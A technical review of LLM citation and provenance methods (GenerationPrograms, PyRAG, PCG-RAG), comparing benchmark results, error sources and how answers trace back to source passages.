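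Research on repeated rewriting suggests that independence is a poor assumption. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often paraphrasing changes the certainty of a statement. The five models they tested changed it in 37.5% to 64% of sentences about scientific findings, and most models increased certainty more often than they reduced it. This matters for citation because "X may cause Y" does not entail "X causes Y", although "X causes Y" does entail "X may cause Y".

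They then had each model paraphrase its own output five times. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round, and the rate then levelled off. For sentences from radiology reports, the rate kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. If each round had carried an independent 20% risk of a permanent change, the figure after five would have been 67%. A sentence that doesn't become more certain in the first round may therefore be less likely to do so in later rounds than this calculation assumes.

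Much longer chains can badly distort a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. By the tenth round through Thai, a news story about a lorry driver fined after his load fell off had become a story about a fined bus. With the same model and news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French, so the type of step matters as well as the number. A program with two or three English-to-English edits carries much less risk.

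The two studies disagree about whether it helps to lower the temperature, which makes a model's word choice less random. Mohamed and colleagues found less distortion at lower temperatures, but Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero, the setting Wan and colleagues used for GPT-4o, made changes in certainty more common. When the models were told to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. A planner could include such a request in its instructions, but many errors would remain.

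### Citations that the claim does not need

GenerationPrograms cites every leaf, even if nothing from that sentence reaches the answer. Suppose the planner writes `compression(fusion(S3, S17))` with an instruction to keep only the river's starting point, and the result is "The Ohio begins in Pittsburgh." S3 alone supports this. S17 gave the river's length and rank, which the compression removed, but it is still cited because it is a leaf. Under ALCE's rules, recall for this sentence is 1 and precision is 1/2.

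Edits higher in the tree can remove content but not citations, so the output may cite a sentence that no longer contributes to it. A planner can avoid this by choosing the right sentences at the start. For example, `compression(S3)` would have produced the same claim with one citation.

Fusion can also leave out one of its inputs. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counted a sentence as a fusion of two others only if it contained at least two content words from each that the other lacked. The fused Ohio sentence from Wan and colleagues passes this test, but S17 contributes just two such words, "largest" and "tributary". If the module had kept to the length and endpoint, as instructed, S17 would have added nothing, because the full version of S3 gives both.

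An unnecessary citation does not always lower the precision score. The full version of S17 also gives the river's length and endpoint, so if a claim stated only those two facts, two sources would each entail it on their own. The rules of Gao and colleagues would count both citations as precise.

Lin and colleagues offer a stricter standard. They call provenance minimal if removing any sentence from it changes the answer. Testing this on whole papers of about 9,000 tokens, by removing one sentence at a time, took more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question. A program tree with two or three leaves would need only a few extra runs, so a program could make this trimming practical.

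### Repairing individual steps

Fusion has a history of producing unsupported sentences. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, examined five leading summarizers of the time and found that their fused sentences were mostly grammatical but often unfaithful to the article. In a program, a checker can locate such an error and correct it without rewriting the rest of the answer. Wan and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

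1. Use AutoAIS to test whether each module's inputs entail its output.
2. If they do, keep the output. If they don't, run that module again to produce five candidates, with the temperature raised to 1.0 so that they differ.
3. Use the first candidate that passes the test. If none passes, use the first candidate anyway.

For the last sentence about religious education, the checker would compare the claim about brainstorming with S15 and S16. If it detected the problem, the system would rerun that fusion and leave the other three sentences unchanged. In a nested program, it makes sense to work from the leaves upward, so that later modules receive the repaired text.

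Wan and colleagues generated new candidates instead of asking the model to correct itself, because earlier research had found self-correction to be of limited use. Only 4.5% of module calls on LFQA needed repair. Direct citation has no separate steps to rerun, so for comparison they had ALCE's method write five complete answers and kept the one with the best AutoAIS score. This improved citation quality but took much longer, and the citation scores stayed below those of programs run without repair.

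The system can repair an error only if AutoAIS detects it, and it will accept any candidate that AutoAIS wrongly classifies as supported. The same weakness inflated the automatic scores when Gao and colleagues used AutoAIS to choose among answers. The final rule in step 3 also allows an unsupported sentence to remain even after AutoAIS has rejected it.

The test doesn't check whether a sentence is useful or follows the planner's instruction. A candidate that copies its source word for word normally passes. The overlong sentence about the Ohio would probably pass too, because its details come from S3 and S17, even though the instruction was to give only the river's length and endpoint.

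## GenerationPrograms compared with direct citation

Wan and colleagues compared GenerationPrograms with direct citation by running ALCE's prompt on the same questions with the same language model. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, and a second set used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The questions were the 948 in ASQA and the 45 in LFQA, which Slobodkin and colleagues had also used. Wan and colleagues also report better citations on a third task, summarizing several documents together.

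Each method cited whole documents in some tests and single sentences in others. For ASQA, a "document" is one of ALCE's short passages. The answer score for ASQA is exact match, the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the generated answer. For LFQA, it is ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the generated answer shares with a reference answer.

| Model and task | Unit cited | F1, ALCE | F1, programs | Answer score, ALCE | Answer score, programs |
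|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ASQA | Passage | 62.7 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o, ASQA | Sentence | 54.2 | 79.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o, LFQA | Document | 55.4 | 94.4 | 39.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o, LFQA | Sentence | 54.0 | 82.8 | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama, ASQA | Passage | 72.0 | 80.6 | 51.8 | 46.1 |
| Llama, ASQA | Sentence | 56.2 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama, LFQA | Document | 62.1 | 91.3 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
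| Llama, LFQA | Sentence | 52.4 | 86.3 | 32.5 | 24.8 |

The programs had better citations but lower answer scores in all eight comparisons. Their lead in citation F1 ranged from 9 to 39 points. It was smallest for Llama citing passages on ASQA, partly because Llama was better than GPT-4o at direct citation there and worse at writing programs.

GPT-4o judged the document-level citations for LFQA, so in the main tests it graded its own text. This is unlikely to explain the lead, because the programs were still 29 points ahead when GPT-4o judged text written by Llama.

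### Passages suit direct citation better than sentences

Direct citation may have been at a disadvantage in the sentence-level tests. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 585 questions about long documents and cite their sources in the same pass. The researchers divided each document into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. They compared only statements that cited about the same total amount of text, because larger units would otherwise give a claim more supporting text.

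Citation F1 was lowest with units of one or two sentences and usually highest with four or eight. When Llama 3.3 70B cited four to seven sentences in total, its F1 was 0.51 with single sentences and 0.69 with units of four. The margins of error for these figures overlap, but in all 16 combinations of model and amount cited, the best unit was larger than the smallest available. In one example, a sentence names Alberic III and the sentences after it give the relationship in question without repeating his name. The model cited only the sentence with the name, which did not support the claim.

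ALCE's passages are about 100 words long, or roughly four to six sentences, which is close to the best size in these tests. The passage-level results for ASQA are therefore probably the fairest comparison in the table. In those results, the programs scored 24 points higher than direct citation with GPT-4o and 9 points higher with Llama.

### Most of the gain is in recall

The paper's appendix gives precision and recall separately for GPT-4o:

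| Task | Unit cited | Precision, ALCE | Precision, programs | Recall, ALCE | Recall, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Passage | 67.3 | 85.1 | 63.2 | 91.6 |
| ASQA | Sentence | 55.3 | 76.8 | 59.0 | 85.3 |
| LFQA | Document | 88.2 | 99.2 | 46.8 | 91.1 |
| LFQA | Sentence | 58.2 | 76.7 | 55.6 | 93.7 |

Both measures improved in every row, but recall improved more. The difference is clearest for documents on LFQA, where ALCE's precision was already 88.2. When GPT-4o cited a document directly, the citation was usually a good one, but it often cited nothing at all. It left 40.0% of its LFQA sentences and 25.8% of its ASQA sentences without a citation. With Llama, the figures were 24.7% and 28.4% for documents, and 58.5% and 33.1% for sentences. (The paper's table for Llama labels this column as entailment, but the zeros for GenerationPrograms show that it holds uncited sentences.)

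GenerationPrograms left no sentence uncited, as its design guarantees, so that zero isn't evidence that the planner chose good sources. It does have a large effect on recall. Under ALCE's rules an uncited sentence scores 0, which means that ALCE's recall for documents on LFQA could not have exceeded 60%. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

*Support among cited sentences = recall ÷ share of sentences with a citation*

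For ALCE, this gives 46.8 ÷ 60.0 = 78% on LFQA and 63.2 ÷ 74.2 = 85% on ASQA, compared with about 91% and 92% for GenerationPrograms. If ALCE had cited a source for every sentence, and the new citations had been as good as the existing ones, its recall would have risen by 31 points on LFQA and 22 on ASQA, closing 70% to 80% of the gap with GenerationPrograms. This is approximate because the paper averages its scores over answers and the uncited sentences might have been harder to support.

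Some of those sentences may not have needed a source. ALCE's answer about religious education in public schools opens by calling the question "complex and contentious" without a citation. A reader would hardly need one there, but the scoring counts its absence as a failure.

Wan and colleagues did not compare GenerationPrograms with direct citation plus a simple check that sends back any answer with an uncited sentence. Their results therefore don't show how much of the method's lead comes from writing a program and how much comes from requiring a citation for every sentence.

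At sentence level, the programs' precision was well below their recall (76.7 against 93.7 on LFQA), probably because the system cites every leaf of a tree, even those the claim doesn't need.

### Which modules make unsupported changes

Wan and colleagues used AutoAIS to check whether each module's output followed from its inputs. The planner chose different operations for the two tasks:

| Module | Share of calls, ASQA | Outputs supported, ASQA | Share of calls, LFQA | Outputs supported, LFQA |
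|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 38.3% | 90.4% | 76.8% | 96.3% |
| Compression | 53.0% | 85.0% | 16.4% | 91.7% |
| Paraphrase | 8.7% | 82.8% | 6.8% | 93.1% |

Fusion had the highest rate of support on both tasks. In Summarization Programs it was by far the least reliable module, while compression never added information. GPT-4o writes much better than the small BART models that Saha and colleagues used, but that doesn't explain why the order changed. One possible reason is that a fusion takes at least two sentences as input, so the classifier has more text in which to find support.

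The planner's instructions could also be a cause, since the modules in Summarization Programs received no instructions. In the program about religious education, the instruction for the paraphrase that changed the meaning of S4 was to "emphasize the educational benefits" of exposing students to religious texts. Such an instruction may lead a module to overstate its source.

### How far to trust the judge

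GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 78.1% of the time on 50 examples, which is typical of automatic judges. The Qwen model that Wang and colleagues used as a judge agreed with people 81.0% of the time. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports that even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scores only about 80% on AttributionBench, which tests the same yes-or-no judgment.

If the judge gets one in five verdicts wrong regardless of which system wrote the text, its errors will shrink the measured gap between the systems, so that a true gap of 50 points looks like one of 30. The errors could create a false lead only if they favored one system. They might, since program outputs stay close to the wording of their sources and a judge may be more lenient when the wording matches. Fifty examples are too few to test for that, and the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each system.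 Such a bias could account for a few points of the gap, but probably not for 39.

### Whether the answers are worse

With GPT-4o, the programs' answers scored 3 points lower than ALCE's on ASQA and 7 to 8 points lower on LFQA. Wan and colleagues argue that the loss comes mostly from style, since only ALCE's prompt gives the model finished answers to imitate. The programs' answers also tend to be longer. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so an answer that gives the right information in a different style can score lower.

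A language model graded the correctness of answers on LFQA, using a method that earlier research had found to match human judgments closely. ALCE scored 87.5 and GenerationPrograms 86.7, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.6). ALCE's ROUGE-L score was higher, at 39.9 compared with 32.3 for GenerationPrograms.

Two native English speakers, who were not authors and did not know the paper, then rated how closely answers to 25 of the questions matched the reference answers in content, on a scale from 1 to 5. ALCE averaged 3.8 and GenerationPrograms 4.3 (p = 0.03).

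Wan and colleagues conclude that their method does not reduce correctness and may improve it, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), a comparison of citation methods, used 100 examples for each method and dataset in its human evaluation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. A sample of 25 can still give a significant result, but significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. Longer answers can also include more of the reference's content, and evaluators looking for matching content may not mark them down for the rest. Since the model judge found no difference, the safest reading is that the two methods are about equally correct on LFQA.

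The argument from style is much weaker for ASQA, and Wan and colleagues ran neither check there. Exact match checks whether specific short answers appear anywhere in the text, so it doesn't penalize extra words, and a longer response has more chances to include those answers. The programs' responses still contained fewer of the expected answers than ALCE's. The loss was 3 points with GPT-4o, or about 7% of ALCE's total, and 5 to 6 points with Llama, or about 10%.

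This loss is probably real. A compression can remove a name or date needed to answer the question, or the planner can leave out the sentence that contains it. ALCE's uncited sentences may also include correct answers from the model's memory, which would raise its exact match and lower its citation recall. This is less likely with a program because every sentence has to start from a source.

On LFQA, both methods scored 1.3 out of 3 for fluency and 3.0 out of 5 for coherence under G-Eval, even though the modules in GenerationPrograms write each sentence without seeing the others. But 1.3 is oddly low for text by GPT-4o, which suggests that the measure was not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

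### Filtering the sources first

A planner may overlook useful sentences in sources as long as LFQA's, so Wan and colleagues also tested programs that worked from summaries. These are the results for GenerationPrograms with GPT-4o and document-level citations:

| What the planner reads | Exact match, ASQA | F1, ASQA | ROUGE-L, LFQA | F1, LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 41.0 | 87.1 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
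| Sentences copied from them (extractive) | 39.3 | 87.2 | 38.4 | 87.7 |
| A newly written summary (abstractive) | 38.8 | 77.2 | 36.1 | 81.2 |
| Copied sentences, then rewritten | 39.6 | 82.8 | 39.2 | 88.1 |

The paper's text says that extractive summarization raised citation F1 by 3.8 points on ASQA and 2.9 on LFQA, but its table shows those gains for ALCE (3.7 and 2.9 from the rounded figures). In the table, GenerationPrograms gained 0.1 on ASQA and lost 6.7 on LFQA. When Llama wrote the programs, F1 for its sentence-level citations also fell, from 68.9 to 62.5 on ASQA and from 86.3 to 80.2 on LFQA.

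With GPT-4o on LFQA, nearly all of the loss was in recall, which fell from 91.1 to 82.1, while precision fell by only about one point. Inexact copying may partly explain this. The model was instructed to copy sentences exactly, and an exact copy is always faithful to its source. But the extractive summaries scored 97.8 on LFQA and 92.0 on ASQA with MiniCheck, which tests whether a summary is faithful to a document. Either some of MiniCheck's results were wrong or some of the copies were inexact. If a program edits an inexact copy, the citation points to a document that says something slightly different.

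Abstractive summaries did the most harm, since any error in them carried over into the answer with a citation attached.

Extractive filtering can still be worthwhile for long documents. On LFQA, it raised the programs' ROUGE-L to 38.4, close to ALCE's 39.4 on full documents, and their citation F1 was still 32 points higher than ALCE's. On ASQA, where the sources are much shorter, it lowered exact match and did not improve the citations. The paper also says that extractive summarization makes Llama's answers more accurate, but its results show this only for LFQA. On ASQA, Llama's exact match fell for both methods.

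### Repairing one step or choosing among whole answers

With GPT-4o and sentence-level citations, repairing single modules and choosing the best of five ALCE answers gave these results:

| Method | F1, ASQA | F1, LFQA | Exact match, ASQA | ROUGE-L, LFQA | Seconds per LFQA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 54.2 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 39.9 | 3.7 |
| ALCE, best of five | 77.9 | 69.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 30.0 |
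| Programs | 79.4 | 82.8 | 41.0 | 32.3 | 12.7 |
| Programs with repair | 83.4 | 85.5 | 41.1 | 32.4 | 14.5 |

Choosing the best of five answers helped ALCE far more than repair helped the programs. On ASQA it raised ALCE's F1 by 24 points, to within 1.5 points of programs without repair. ALCE's precision (81.9) was then higher than the programs' precision even with repair (80.6), and only its recall was lower. Its exact match also stayed about 2 points higher. So on short sources, a developer can get most of the benefit by sampling several ordinary answers and checking them. On LFQA the programs kept a lead of more than 13 points.

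The best-of-five scores are probably inflated, though, as scores were when Gao and colleagues chose answers by automatic score. Scores with repair have the same problem, but scores without it don't, because no classifier helped select those programs.

Direct citation is the fastest method if nobody checks the result, taking 3.7 seconds per question compared with 12.7 for a program. Programs are faster when checking is included, because ALCE's best-of-five method took 30.0 seconds, about eight times as long as a single answer, while repair added only 1.8 seconds to a program because so few modules needed it. Generating ALCE's five answers in parallel would reduce the wait but not the computation.

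### Adding citations to an existing answer

The program for the Ohio River question is an example of adding citations to a finished answer, here a two-sentence reference answer. The first sentence gives the river's starting point, where the Allegheny and Monongahela meet in Pittsburgh. The second gives its length, 981 miles, and its end at Cairo, Illinois, where it drains into the Mississippi.

The planner's program rebuilt the first sentence by compressing S3 and the second by fusing S3 and S17. The rebuilt answer, whose second sentence was too long, had a ROUGE-L of 60 against the original. Over the whole test, the rebuilt answers averaged 58.9 on ROUGE-1, 41.2 on ROUGE-2 and 50.7 on ROUGE-L. The typical program's output therefore overlaps a good deal with the original but clearly differs from it.

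Wan and colleagues scored the citations by comparing them with the sentences listed as correct in the test data. This is stricter than an entailment check, because a program gets no credit for citing a different sentence with the same meaning. They report a sentence-level F1 of 47.4 for GenerationPrograms and 7.8 for the next best method, which was prompting a model to name the sentences.

The F1 score of 47.4 does not fit the listed precision of 53.4 and recall of 37.3, which have a harmonic mean of 43.9. Elsewhere in the paper, F1 is a little lower than the harmonic mean, as happens when F1 is calculated for each answer and then averaged. This method can never give a figure above the harmonic mean, so at least one of the three numbers is probably wrong. The error makes little difference to the comparison, since 43.9 would still be far above 7.8.

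Wan and colleagues describe these citations as "contributive", meaning that they identify the sources that influenced the answer. That claim is too strong for an answer the system did not write. S3 alone supports the whole second sentence of the reference answer, so `compression(S3)` would have explained it as well as the fusion did. Someone who knew the Ohio well could also have written both sentences without reading S3 or S17, and the planner could still have produced the same program.

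A program of this kind is one possible way to get from the sources to the answer. A close match between the rebuilt sentence and the original is good evidence that the cited sentences contain the necessary information, which helps readers who want to check the original.

### A test by other researchers

*TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GenerationPrograms as a way of adding citations to answers about tables. Given a question, an answer and a table, each method had to find the cells that support the answer. The researchers turned each row into short factual sentences, gave every cell its own label and ran the original system unchanged with GPT-4o. They scored it against about 1,500 hand-labeled examples from ToTTo and FetaQA, which use Wikipedia tables, and AITQA, which uses tables from airlines' financial reports.

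| Method | Precision / recall, ToTTo | Precision / recall, FetaQA | Precision / recall, AITQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples | 14.5 / 10.1 | 27.4 / 17.8 | 2.2 / 4.3 |
| GenerationPrograms | 29.4 / 13.6 | 50.8 / 15.7 | 30.3 / 67.1 |
| Search for likely rows, then prompting | 39.8 / 37.0 | 52.1 / 46.2 | 32.0 / 66.7 |
| TraceBack | 74.2 / 67.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 95.2 |

GenerationPrograms mostly did better than plain prompting, as it had in Wan and colleagues' own test, but by a smaller margin. On FetaQA, its recall was slightly lower than that of plain prompting. A simple search followed by a prompt matched GenerationPrograms on AITQA and found about three times as many of the right cells on the other two datasets. TraceBack, built by the researchers who ran this comparison, did much better than all the others.

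Tables are hard for a system designed to edit sentences. If an answer gives the length of an event as 50 seconds, the supporting cells may be a start time and an end time, and shortening, rewording or merging sentences cannot subtract one from the other. The human labels include such cells even when their values don't appear in the answer. Wan and colleagues say that reasoning over several steps is outside the scope of their method, so TraceBack's results do not contradict theirs. But TraceBack's results do suggest that their method's large lead in after-the-fact citation depended partly on weak baselines.

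No one appears to have published a rerun of the main comparison or a test of GenerationPrograms on a model newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Its lead could well be smaller today, because much of it came from sentences without citations, and a model that follows instructions more reliably should leave fewer of those. Citing single sentences may remain difficult for longer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, had an F1 of only 0.39 when it drew on 16 to 31 sentences and had to cite them in pairs. Its score nearly doubled with the best unit size.

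## PyRAG: programs that search for their own evidence

GenerationPrograms can only edit sentences that an earlier search has found. That search uses the question as the user wrote it, which doesn't work when the question leaves out a name the search needs. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) gives the example of a question about when a battle began at the birthplace of the performer of *III*. One search has to find that the performer is Stanton Moore, a second has to find his birthplace, and only then can a third look for the battle. A program that works on a fixed set of sentences can't cite the passage about the battle unless the initial search happened to return it.

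Kim and colleagues studied 279 questions from MuSiQue, a collection of multi-hop questions, each of which chains two to four simple questions into one. For all 279, a search on the full question had not been enough to answer it. The top five passages from that search included all the necessary evidence for only 7.9% of the questions. When the system searched for the parts separately and kept the best five passages overall, the figure was 42.7%.

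PyRAG, which Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, puts the searches inside the program.

### How a PyRAG program runs

PyRAG divides the work among three prompted models. The first splits the question into sub-questions that each need one search. The second, a model specialized in code, writes a Python program that answers them in order. The third answers each sub-question when the program calls it. The program has two functions:

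- `retrieve(query)` searches Wikipedia and returns five passages.
- `answer(query, docs)` gives a model a sub-question and some passages, and returns a short phrase such as a name or a date. If the program leaves out `docs`, the model has only the text of the query.

The running example is "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?" The code release, *PyRAG*, by GasolSun36, includes this program for it (with different variable names):

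```python
hoyer_docs = retrieve("When was Jed Hoyer born?")
hoyer = answer("When was Jed Hoyer born?", hoyer_docs)

henry_docs = retrieve("When was John William Henry II born?")
henry = answer("When was John William Henry II born?", henry_docs)

final_answer = answer(
    f"Given: Jed Hoyer was born {hoyer}, "
    f"John William Henry II was born {henry}. "
    f"Answer the question: Who is older, "
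    f"Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?")
```

Python replaces each name in curly brackets with the value of that variable. The trace has five steps:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `retrieve`, Hoyer's birth | Five passages, the first from the article on Jed Hoyer |
| 2 | `answer`, with those passages | December 7, 1973 |
| 3 | `retrieve`, Henry's birth | Five passages, the first from the article on John W. Henry |
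| 4 | `answer`, with those passages | September 13, 1949 |
| 5 | `answer`, with no passages | John William Henry II |

These two searches don't depend on each other. The planner's prompt includes a harder example, about whether the director of *Inception* or of *Jurassic Park* was born earlier. The program in that example stores the first director's name in `director1` and then calls `retrieve(f"When was {director1} born?")`. The planner writes that line before any search has found the director's name.

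Python code can also do the last step. On their project page, Sun and colleagues show a second version of the Hoyer program that extracts the two dates and compares them in code. In another example, the program subtracts 1910 from 1939 to work out that Virginia Bruce was 29 when she starred in *Let Freedom Ring*. (Subtracting years can be off by one, depending on the birthday.) However, the prompt printed in the paper tells the planner not to parse the text that `answer` returns and to end every program with a call to `answer`. The examples show what such programs can do, but they are probably not typical of what that prompt produces.

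### Repairing the program and widening the search

If the planner's code isn't valid Python, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to three times. If valid code fails while running, for example because it uses a variable before giving it a value, the planner receives the question, the code and the error message, and can make up to three repairs. The Python interpreter produces these errors, so they don't depend on a model's judgment of its own work.

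PyRAG handles missing evidence separately. When `answer` returns "unknown" or a similar phrase, the system repeats that search, retrieving ten passages instead of five. In a sample of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop collection based on Wikipedia, about 5% needed a repair and about 20% needed a wider search.

Neither mechanism catches a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. In one of the paper's failure cases, a program requests an agent's clients and gets back a single string of names beginning with LeBron James. It then loops over the string one character at a time and makes more than 400 calls to find the birthdays of "L", "e" and so on. Python raises no error because looping over a string is legal. In another case, the program fails to find which city contains Kirton End, so it stores "unknown" as the city and searches for the population of "unknown" in the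 2001 census. It returns 12,790 instead of the correct figure, 35,124. Both faults are obvious to someone who reads the trace.

### How accurate the answers are

Sun and colleagues tested PyRAG on five collections with Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They score answers by exact match, which here requires the whole answer to be the same as a reference answer. For ASQA, exact match required only that the expected short answers appear somewhere in the text. "Plain" is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with one search.

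| Collection | Plain, 7B | PyRAG, 7B | Plain, 72B | PyRAG, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (one search is enough) | 26.7 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 45.5 |
| HotpotQA | 28.9 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 52.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.9 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 44.4 |
| MuSiQue | 4.7 | 11.8 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Bamboogle | 16.0 | 41.5 | 21.6 | 45.5 |
| Average | 19.0 | 30.8 | 26.5 | 40.9 |

A single search is a weak baseline for multi-hop questions. ITER-RETGEN, an earlier method that alternates between searching and writing, averaged 26.2 with the smaller model and 36.3 with the larger, so PyRAG led it by 4.6 points with both. Much of that lead comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and without it the lead is less than 3 points.

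The 72B results are also odd because PyRAG and its three multi-step rivals improved on their 7B scores by almost identical amounts. All four gained 12.0 points on PopQA and 4.0 on Bamboogle, and their gains on each of the other collections were within 0.3 points of one another. Separate runs of four different methods would rarely agree so closely, and the paper doesn't explain why these did. Until someone reruns the tests, the 72B results add little to the 7B ones.

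Sun and colleagues also tested versions of PyRAG with parts removed, using the 7B models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle. Plain retrieval averaged 21.3 across the three datasets, and full PyRAG averaged 36.3. Splitting the question helped a little, writing a plan without running it helped more, and running the program gave the largest gain.

Replacing the code model with the ordinary Qwen model as planner lowered PyRAG's scores by 1.8 points on HotpotQA, 6.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.0 on Bamboogle. That would leave it at 32.2 and 26.5 on the first two, slightly below ITER-RETGEN's 32.5 and 28.9, but still well ahead on Bamboogle. In plain retrieval, the code model made almost no difference. PyRAG's advantage on ordinary multi-hop questions therefore seems to depend on a planner that is good at writing code.

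In a further version, PyRAG-RL, the team trained all three models by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how well the final answer matched the reference. These are the results with the 7B model on four collections, with averages recalculated from the columns:

| Collection | Plain retrieval | StepSearch | ReSearch | PyRAG-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.9 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 40.5 |
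| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.9 | 36.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| MuSiQue | 4.7 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 20.7 |
| Bamboogle | 16.0 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 46.1 |
| Average | 17.1 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 39.2 |

The paper's average for plain retrieval here is 21.3, which excludes MuSiQue. StepSearch and ReSearch train a model to search as it reasons in ordinary text. PyRAG-RL and ReSearch are effectively tied, each ahead on two collections, so writing a program gives no clear gain in accuracy once both kinds of system are trained.

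Kim and colleagues ran PyRAG with a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. It scored 41.2, while their own system, Hi-Q, scored 47.9. Hi-Q checks whether the passages retrieved for each query answer it, and splits the query only if they don't. Kim and colleagues argue that PyRAG's repairs fix the code without identifying which query was too broad to retrieve the evidence needed.

### Tracing an answer back to its passages

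Sun and colleagues measured exact match and the number of model calls. They did not evaluate citations, so PyRAG has no citation score to compare with the F1 of GenerationPrograms.

PyRAG produces citations of a kind. The prompt for `answer` requires the model to use only the supplied passages and, in its reasoning, to cite the ones it relies on with labels such as "Doc [1]". But the system extracts the short answer and passes only that to the program. The variable `henry` therefore contains a date without its source, and the final call receives two dates and no passages, so the model has nothing to cite at that step.

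A reader, or a tool, could recover the sources by following the variables backward:

*sources(retrieve(q)) = the passages returned ∪ the sources of every variable inserted in q*

*sources(answer(q, docs)) = sources(docs) ∪ the sources of every variable inserted in q*

For the Hoyer question, these rules lead from the final answer to the two dates, and from there to ten passages. Suppose only one passage in each set of five gives the birth date. The ten passages together support the answer, so citation recall is 1, but eight are unnecessary, so precision is 2/10. If the system kept the "Doc" markers and the model chose the right passages, the answer would cite only those two and precision would be 1.

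The variables inserted in queries matter when one search depends on another. A passage that gives Christopher Nolan's date of birth may not mention *Inception*, so a reader also needs the earlier passage that identifies him as the film's director.

Some programs need more than these two rules. In one example, the question is whether two films are both American documentaries. The program runs four searches, tests the four answers with an `if` statement and sets the final answer to "no". The planner wrote that word directly into the code, without a variable, so the only way to find its sources is to follow the test that selected it. A full record of the run makes this possible. It would also cover calculations, such as Virginia Bruce's age, that GenerationPrograms cannot express.

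As with GenerationPrograms, a correct list of sources doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In one failure case, according to the stored answers, Robert Erskine Childers was from England and Henry Roth was not. The final call was meant to determine which of the two was from England, but it returned "Neither".

Conversely, a program can get a step wrong and still score full marks on exact match, which checks only the final answer. One question asks which Mexican Formula One driver has been on the podium besides the Force India driver born in 1990. The wider search was supposed to identify the Force India driver, but it returned two names, Pedro Rodríguez and Sergio Pérez. The program's final answer, Pedro Rodríguez, was still correct.

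A model can also answer from memory. The 7B model averaged 12.0 without retrieval, compared with PyRAG's 30.8, which is good evidence that the passages helped overall. But we can't tell from these averages which answers the passages helped with, and this becomes harder to tell as models improve. Without retrieval, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered 13.1% of their MuSiQue questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 25.0%. When GPT-5 rewrote sub-questions, it often filled in names that no search had returned. In a PyRAG program, such a name would appear in a later query as if it had come from a source.

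Requiring sources might not reduce accuracy much. When Kim and colleagues made Hi-Q ground every answer in a document, its exact-match score on 634 questions was 47.6, compared with 47.5 without the requirement. Nobody appears to have tried this with PyRAG.

### PCG-RAG: no accepted answer without a source

*PCG-RAG* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2027), a paper from November 2026, makes citations part of how a plan runs. A model writes the plan as an ordered list of sub-questions with named slots. For a question about where a project leader's advisor now works, the sub-questions might be who led the project, who advised `{leader}` and where `{advisor}` works. Unlike PyRAG's programs, the plan contains no Python, so it can't loop or calculate.

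For each sub-question, the model returns an answer, the passages that support it, a list of any missing evidence and one of three labels: supported, provisional or insufficient. The system accepts an answer only if the model has labeled it supported, cited passages for it and listed nothing as missing. Otherwise it searches again for the missing evidence, up to a limit.

A provisional answer can guide a search but shouldn't be treated as an established fact. Suppose the question asks who converted the London power station that became an art museum in 2000. Battersea, a London power station, is a reasonable first guess, but a search for its architect finds WilkinsonEyre, who worked on a different building from the one in the question. PCG-RAG keeps the original description in the sub-question while it searches, so the museum and the date lead it to Bankside and to Herzog & de Meuron. Keeping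 the description would also prevent PyRAG's mistake with Kirton End, because an unresolved slot would retain its description instead of becoming the word "unknown".

Accepted answers also inherit sources:

*sources(answer) = the passages cited for it ∪ the sources of the accepted answers it depends on*

This is close to the rule in GenerationPrograms, except that the model chooses which passages to cite at each step. If an earlier answer is still provisional, the later answer doesn't inherit its sources, and the later answer's own citations must show that the answer concerns the right person or place. The prompt for the final answer includes an intermediate answer only if all of that intermediate answer's recorded sources also fit.

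PyRAG still relies on the model that proposes each answer to decide whether the passages support it, with no separate entailment check. Its final answer also has no citations. A developer could display the recorded sources, but these don't establish which passages the final answer came from, because the last prompt may contain other passages and includes an instruction to treat the intermediate answers as "working proposals".

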